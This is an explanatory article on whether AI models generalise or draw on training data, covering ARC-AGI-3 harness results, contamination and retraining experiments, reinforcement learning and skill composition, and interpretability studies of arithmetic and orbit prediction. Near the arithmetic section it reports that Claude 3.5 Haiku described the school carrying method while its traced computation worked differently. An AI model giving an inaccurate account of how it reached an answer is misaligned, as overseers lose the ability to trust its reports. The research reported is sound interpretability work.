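ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026, reports results on hidden games with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with it, at a cost of about 26,000 dollars for the whole test. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records, and with this it scored 99.9% for about 19,000 dollars. Later models show gaps of similar size:

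| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness also affects which model appears best. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with an adapter.

The adapter contains no information about the games, so it cannot have supplied their rules. GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that the adapter helped mainly by preserving the model's memory. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, but with the adapter it was already 98.4% at medium effort. More thinking per move apparently made up for some of the thinking that the standard harness had discarded. The adapter score is fairer for comparing the model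 with people, who keep their memories while they play, while the standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This is a more demanding measure than whether it finishes, since a system could finish many games by trying one action after another. ARC Prize observed that the model described unfamiliar games in compact symbols, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. In July, Zeng and colleagues had built a similar strategy into their harness. By September, the model was doing something similar without a harness designed for the purpose, though it may have learned to do this in training.

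Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, where entries run offline, with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize said the team's agent at the June milestone used a small open-weight model that wrote and ran Python code. Another winner at that milestone got its best result after turning off all the extra components in its notebook, and warned that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Faisal reports that the first-prize paper, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search the record with code, an approach that also addresses the memory problem.

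### New learning or well-prepared solvers

A system that finishes a hidden game in fewer actions than most people must have learned something during the game, because the rules were not in the prompt and a remembered solution to another game would rarely work. The harness results also support this interpretation, since scores rose when models could keep what they had worked out. Solving the grid puzzles shows learning too, though to a lesser degree. The worked examples make the search for a rule easier, but the solver still has to find the rule without being told it.

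A system can learn at test time and still have practised a great deal beforehand. NVIDIA's 2025 system practised on synthetic puzzles and then adapted to each real one. Leading models have evidently seen public ARC material in training too. They receive the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the Foundation's analysis, notes that models referred to the right colours for those numbers although nobody had mentioned the colours. This does not show that the models had seen the hidden puzzles, but Chollet's formula counts practice on similar puzzles as experience, and the published scores do not adjust for it.

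If high scores came only from familiarity with the format, they should fall sharply when the format changes, as they did in 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Even in November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. But the change of format may not explain the whole drop, because the games also require exploration and a long memory, and OpenAI's experiment showed that the harness had lowered some of the early scores.

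The rise from 0.51% to 99.9% took less than six months and has more than one possible cause. Developers could have trained their models on many games like the 25 examples the Foundation had published. The models may also have become better at learning unfamiliar environments in general. Outside the benchmark, OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, so many of its mechanics may have been familiar.

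Researchers could separate these explanations better by testing models on a new format before developers have any examples to practise on, with a harness that preserves reasoning from the start. They could also give people and models the same number of practice games. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 was not such a test, because developers could already practise on public games from a preview the Foundation released in July 2025.

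### Where Chollet and his critics stand

OpenAI mainly complained that the Foundation had tested its own harness as well as the model. Chollet accepted much of this. In remarks quoted by The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but considered this acceptable if the tester clearly reports the settings and costs. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate score, while a harness like Schema is much harder to justify.

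Sceptics of the benchmark object that developers have optimised for it, as The Decoder argued about ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The Foundation raised a related worry in *ARC Prize 2025*, which concluded that reasoning models' performance still depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this created new forms of contamination. The rapid success on ARC-AGI-3 weakens the strongest version of that criticism, because systems had to discover the hidden games' new rules by acting, but it doesn't rule out extensive practice on similar games.

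The Foundation now describes the best systems as neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic, which leaves open whether their methods count as built-in structure. It still defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and presents each new ARC test as a search for the remaining gap. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

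## Experiments in which the training data are known

AI companies keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot tell how much a model with a high score on the ARC-AGI puzzles has trained on similar ones. They can check for contamination only indirectly. Researchers who have the training data can search it for items that resemble each test problem and check whether the model does better on problems with more such items. They can also remove those items, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs, or build the whole training set themselves.

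Searching the training data is possible for models of realistic size, but it mostly yields correlations. Removing examples and retraining gives better evidence of cause, though retraining takes a lot of computation and the result depends on what the researchers count as similar. Building the data gives the most control but usually limits researchers to small networks and artificial tasks.

### Searching the training text

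Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They then asked GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights trained on the Pile, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. Accuracy on the consecutive numbers 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 points. Even the rare numbers appeared in the text on the order of millions of times.

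Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused these differences. Frequent numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, regardless of how often one has seen either. As with the less familiar number bases, the model might also know the procedure but make more mistakes with rarer numbers. On addition problems, GPT-J got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. There was no gap when it converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, but near-perfect accuracy leaves no room for one.

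Counting numbers does not show which documents a model drew on for a particular answer. In principle, researchers could find out by deleting one document, retraining the model and checking whether the answer became less probable, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with influence functions. The influence of a document $d$ on an answer is

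$$I(d) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

where $f$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability, $L(d)$ is the model's error in predicting the document, and $\nabla$ marks how each changes with the weights. The matrix $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the final weights. The score is high when the adjustments that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable.

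Ruis and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million pretraining documents by how much they influenced the models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the maths problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the researchers counted an answer as present if its steps appeared in separate documents.

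The documents that influenced answers to maths questions often explained or demonstrated a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model's answer included a formula or code for calculating slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, whereas answers to most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents.

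The sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such elementary arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they also found the results of individual steps in the sample, but in documents that had little influence. Their results are good evidence that a model can apply a method from its training text to new numbers. The experiment does not test whether a model can work out a method it has never seen, because the method was in the text and the researchers had chosen kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time.

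### Removing images and retraining

Two experiments by overlapping teams removed different images from the training data of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions, and came to different conclusions. CLIP models trained on hundreds of millions of web images recognise sketches and paintings much better than networks trained on the photographs in ImageNet. Web collections contain many sketches, but researchers had often taken this better performance as a sign of strong generalisation.

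In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 million web images plus the ImageNet training set. They removed the roughly 8.3 million web images that resembled a test sketch more closely than the nearest ImageNet image did, then trained a new model from scratch. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They would have expected about 14% from an ImageNet-trained network that did equally well on photographs, so near copies of the test images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

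For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles of image instead. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They used the classifier to collect 57 million web photographs, then trained CLIP on this set and on two others of the same size.

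| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy fell only on renditions, so the photographs were not worse training material in general. The ratio of the first model's accuracy on renditions to the last model's also stayed about the same as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is little reason to expect that more photographs alone would close the gap.

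The two experiments reached different conclusions because the first left at least 11 million renditions in the training set. If it removed a sketch of a dog, the model could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from drawings of cats. The test then required little more than a new combination of a familiar object and a familiar style, as in the held-out splits of SCAN. The second experiment removed the style itself. Together, the results suggest that CLIP performs well on new images in a familiar style and much worse on images in a new style. It is less certain whether CLIP can combine objects and styles, because the first experiment may also have left in sketches of the same objects that looked less like the test images.

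The models did learn something about drawings from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. People recognise drawings easily, but they also see drawings in picture books as children.

### Building the training set

Even after researchers remove material from a web collection, they have to guess what else in it might help the model. Some avoid this by training language models only on old texts, and others by generating every example themselves. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) generated all their training data to study how a transformer learns from examples in its prompt.

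Each of their tasks is a list of eight weights, $w$. The prompt contains up to 16 inputs $x$ with outputs $y = w \cdot x$ plus random noise, and the transformer has to predict each output from the pairs before it. During pretraining, the tasks came from a fixed set of $M$. A network can succeed on these by remembering the set or by learning a general method, and for each strategy mathematics supplies the best possible version:

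$$\hat{w}_{\text{memory}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

$$\hat{w}_{\text{general}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

The first averages the remembered tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. The second, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the prompt's inputs $X$ and outputs $y$, and shrinks those weights slightly towards zero to allow for noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

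An example with one weight shows how to distinguish the memory method from ridge regression. Suppose the remembered tasks have weights 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt gives four examples in which an input of 1 produces an output of 5. The memory method can estimate at most 3, the nearest remembered weight, while ridge regression estimates 4.7.

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the memory method and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task made the transformer more like the memory method, and above it, more examples made the transformer more like ridge regression. It is surprising that training moved the transformer towards ridge regression, the more general method, because the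 memory method always gives the lowest error on the pretraining tasks.

The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights in a task, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. For a small transformer, adding layers or widening them raised the threshold, perhaps because a network with more capacity can memorise more tasks before it needs a general method.

The new tasks were outside the support of the pretraining distribution, which contained only the $M$ fixed tasks. But they came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the fixed tasks, so they lay among them in the ordinary sense. The experiment shows that a network can generalise from a finite set of linear tasks to linear tasks in general, but it gives no reason to expect success on other kinds of function.

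In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) pretrained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on straight lines and sine waves. Given a few points from either, it identified the right family and continued the curve well. Its predictions were erratic when the points came from a blend in which both a line and a wave contributed substantially. It also predicted poorly on waves with frequencies so extreme that only about 100 of a billion pretraining examples would have had them.

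People seem to handle such blends better, since Schulz and colleagues' participants preferred combined patterns. But those participants had probably seen many rising and seasonal patterns before, whereas the transformer was pretrained only on curves that were either lines or waves. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to repeat the experiment with numbers coded as tokens, as in a language model, but could not get the model to train well.

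*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) extends this approach to chain-of-thought, or written step-by-step reasoning. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then tested them with a different task, problem length or prompt format. They concluded that such reasoning is "a brittle mirage" when a test departs from the training distribution.

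Critics objected that the models were tiny compared with those people use. Size matters here partly because a larger model can learn from much more varied data. Raventós and colleagues' transformer looked like a pure memoriser when trained on 64 tasks and like a general learner when trained on 32,768, so brittleness after narrow training is weak evidence about broadly trained models. The mirage experiments still show that fluent written steps don't prove a model has a general method, since it can learn to produce them for a narrow range of problems.

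Researchers can also add known facts to an existing model. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with facts about invented celebrities, whom no pretraining text could have mentioned. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the models learned some facts only with the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first. When given the second half of such a sentence, the models were no more likely to produce the first half than random words.

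A likely reason is that predicting the next token trains a model to go from the name to the description, but does not directly train it to go from the description to the name. Similarly, in Marcus's identity task, learning to copy three digits did not train the output for the fourth. Later experiments support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversed task for GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversed questions by also training on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. The failure therefore depends on the training method and is not a limit of neural networks as such. However, reverse training supplies the missing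 direction and does not teach the model to infer it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Companies usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct final answers. Researchers can choose the problems for this stage even when they don't know the pretraining text, so they can study whether reinforcement learning adds skills or only makes the model use existing ones more often.

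Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves each in 5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero.

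| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at $k = 128$. Fu and Liu similarly found that reinforcement learning helped mainly on the first attempt on CFQ.

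A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that the models had solved. The original model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming tests, which are harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning selects from reasoning the original model could already produce.

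At large $k$, however, pass@k is a lenient test of whether a model has a skill. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time solves the whole problem in only 0.6% of attempts, yet it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. If further training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it solves the problem 90% of the time. Pass@1024 hardly changes, although most people would say the model knew how to solve the problem only after the further training.

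Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, looked directly for a new skill. They first taught a language model a set of functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles its last letter, applying both in turn changes "abc" to "cbaa". After reinforcement learning, the model could combine the learned functions in pairs it had not been trained on, and in longer chains than those in its training. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model had that task's basic skills. According to a note posted with the paper, the trained model's advantage on difficult problems grew with more attempts, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' pattern.

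*OMEGA* (2025), a study using generated maths problems, had found much less transfer. Models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that required both. The training data probably explain much of the disagreement. *OMEGA* deliberately excluded problems that needed both skills from training, while Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for composing functions and then tested it on other compositions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on single skills did not reliably help with composed tasks, while practice on composed tasks helped with both kinds of task.

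Two further results fit this account. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of maths problems in which the second used the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion weights then scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78% and 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, as in (3 + 5) × 2 = 16. Models trained only by reinforcement learning solved games with more numbers and with expression shapes they had not practised. They remained weak on shapes that put most of the calculation in the right-hand part, even when the number of nested steps was the same, so length alone does not explain their errors.

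Even rewarding models for combining skills may not be enough to teach them to do so. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five small algebra problems. This training greatly improved models that had already studied two-part worked examples, but did not help models that knew only the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

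One explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only correct answers that the model produces by itself, which happens more often with short chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this with chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. After a warm-up on worked compositions, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50% with half the training budget. On an easier set of functions, accuracy rose from 48% to 61%. The model therefore needed examples of composition to get started, but could then improve through its own attempts.

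Combining known skills is also less demanding than finding a new strategy. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on the *OMEGA* problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that adds a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond each model's limit. The method raised pass@256 as well as pass@1 in three model families, but the teacher introduced the new patterns of reasoning, so the gain resembles distillation more than discovery by the model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning without a teacher could take a model beyond what it could do before.

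## Looking for a learned rule inside the network

Networks can reach the same answers by different methods, so even full control of the training data does not show whether a network applies a rule or looks up stored cases. Researchers can also look inside the network and read the numerical value of every weight and activation. If they can work out what those numbers do together, they don't have to infer the method from test answers. Researchers in this field, called mechanistic interpretability, have explained a few small networks almost completely, but large language models only in part.

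### A rule for adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which the count starts again when it reaches a number called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network's task used a modulus of 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest.

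The researchers found that the network turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ sets the frequency. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine, then adds two angles with the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

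With a modulus of 5 and $k = 1$, each step around the circle is 72°. To add 3 and 4, the network would add 216° and 288° to get 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the angle for 2. The scores agree:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $72° \times (7 - c)$ | 504° | 432° | 360° | 288° | 216° |
| Cosine | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 candidates, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on some frequencies scores much lower on others.

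Nanda and colleagues also intervened in the calculation to test whether the network uses the waves found in its weights. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network's error much larger, while removing everything except the five cut the error by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. The first test shows that the network depends on these frequencies, and the other two show that the proposed method accounts for nearly everything the network does.

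According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers solve modular addition with either of two algorithms, which they named "Clock" and "Pizza". Both arrange numbers in circles but combine them differently, and test scores could not have shown which one a network was using.

### Gradual learning behind a sudden success

Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on several tasks of this kind. Nanda and colleagues' network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

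The network learned the rule gradually, although its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. The researchers went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised pairs and did not use those frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it came to rely on the circle method for the training pairs, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. It then lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. A tester who saw only the scores at 9,000 passes would have concluded that the network had merely memorised the pairs, although most of the rule was already in place.

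The main cause seems to be weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights at every training step. The circle method works with smaller weights than memorisation does, so the penalty favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised on this task. Both methods fit the training pairs perfectly, so the choice between them depended on an inductive bias in the training procedure.

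*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes further support for this account. Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. They predicted that a network that had learned the rule could go back to memorisation if it continued training on too few examples, and then observed this "ungrokking". Other researchers caused or prevented grokking by changing the size of the starting weights.

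### Where the rule stops

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the change as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. This description is fair for the pairs the network can take as input. The new pairs lie outside the support of the training distribution, and the network computes their answers by the same procedure it uses for the training pairs.

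But the network has one input for each number from 0 to 112 and none for the modulus, which is built into the angles it uses. Someone who understands clock arithmetic can switch from a 12-hour clock to a 24-hour one, but this network would need retraining to use a different modulus. Nanda and colleagues found similar circuits for other prime moduli in separately trained networks.

The rule could also fail inside that range. If the number 57 never appeared in training, training would not correct the weights from its input, just as it did not correct the weights from the last digit in Marcus's identity task. The network would have no learned angle for 57, even if it added every other number perfectly. A network can therefore contain an exact rule that works only for inputs that training has connected to it. To extrapolate further, it would need to work out a new number's angle from the number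 itself.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods look less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four models released between 2021 and 2024, focusing on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token.

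To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the activations of one part into its calculation for the first. If the copy made 158 less probable or 38 more probable, that part affected the answer. These parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance when everything else was held at its average activation. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation.

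Many of these units respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call the combination a "bag of heuristics". Rough rules can together give an exact answer. In a simplified example, 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule that the answer ends in 8 reduces them to 158, 168 and 178. Only 158 also fits a rule that the answer has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

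The researchers sorted 91% of the most important units into types of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. The classification predicted where accuracy would fall most. On problems to which a type should apply, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Removing any large group of units might damage a network, but switching off units matched to a particular problem did much more harm than switching off the same number from unrelated types.

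The heuristics account was less successful at explaining the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find that too few heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, but on average more units matched those problems than the ones it got right. For those it got wrong, the matched units gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The researchers identified the important parts of the model using only problems it solved, with numbers up to 1,000, so the 96% figure does not show that it uses the same method on other problems.

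The modular addition network also combines several incomplete signals, since no single frequency clearly picks out the answer. But each frequency contributes reliably for every pair of numbers, while the language model's heuristics sometimes fail to respond when they should. For example, a unit that usually responds to an even first number may stay inactive for 226. This could explain why the language model gets many sums right but not all.

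Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They examined saved copies of another model, Pythia, from 23,000 training steps onwards, and found that the heuristics developed gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance throughout. Representing each number as a single token may have encouraged these heuristics, because it hides the digits that people use in column addition. *Clustering and Alignment* reports that Quirke and Barez found parallel calculations for different digit positions in small transformers that received each digit separately.

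In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and reported that it combines approximate and exact methods. One path estimates the sum, while another determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. The second path works like a small lookup table, but it applies to any pair of numbers with those endings. Column addition also relies on memorised sums of single digits, so a general procedure can include memorised parts.

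When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Researchers therefore still need to examine the calculation even when a model gives its own account, as GPT-6 Astra did in the symbolic notes it wrote while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

For more complicated tasks, researchers may not know what to look for inside a network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead studied what a trained network does with a small amount of new data, using a method they call an inductive bias probe.

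Suppose a network has learned to predict legal moves along a short line that starts at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, left, right" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled sequences and ask it to label others. They repeat this with many random labellings. If $m(x)$ is the network's label for a sequence $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is the position where it ends, the two basic measures are

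$$R = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$
$$D = 1 - P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

$R$ is high when sequences ending at the same position get the same label, and $D$ is high when sequences ending at different positions get different labels. Both measures are needed because a network that always outputs 0 has a perfect $R$ but a $D$ of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

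Researchers tested five types of network on the board game Othello. The networks' top choices were legal moves more than 99% of the time, but their probe scores were mediocre. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, which suggests that they had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, but not necessarily the whole position.

The Othello scores also show a weakness of the probe. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 for $R$ and 0.84 for $D$, while the pretrained one scored 0.70 and 0.62. Yet pretraining raised accuracy from 75% to 96% on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces. The pretrained network had evidently learned something useful about the board that these scores did not measure, although networks with better scores generally did better on new tasks.

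For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems. By Newton's laws, the next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. When the researchers trained the network further on small datasets built from those quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

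They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program searched for a short formula that fitted each of five samples of the network's predictions, and found a different one each time. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples from a simple predictor that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

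Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, the five samples were drawn at random from one fine-tuned network's predictions on the same test set, so they are unlikely to reflect five separate laws. A simpler explanation is that the predictions fit no short formula, so the search found a different accidental pattern in each sample. The control still shows that the network failed to apply Newton's law to the new task.

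In a smaller test in 2025, researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten force values from each of five solar systems without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were also poor. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, still thought in September 2026 that AI models could not infer general laws from sparse data.

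### Whether the law was missing or hidden

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the orbit network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens start with unrelated random embeddings, so the network has to use its training data to learn that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours. It learned these spatial relations only roughly, which made the distance $r$ hard to calculate.

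Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough. Over a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{before}} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

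where the acceleration $\vec a$ comes from the gravitational force at the current position. With a long record, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler did.

The researchers tested for both methods with linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The table gives the share of variation that the best probes explained.

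| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The networks with the longer record had a less Newtonian representation but predicted orbits more accurately over many steps. An ellipse is also an exact rule for a single planet around a fixed sun, but it would fail if a third body pulled the planet off course. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based method to extrapolate better to such unfamiliar cases, but describe this as speculation.

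Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the original network contained much of the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the pretrained weights unchanged and trained only a linear probe to read off the force. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the network's representations of speed and distance weakened during fine-tuning.

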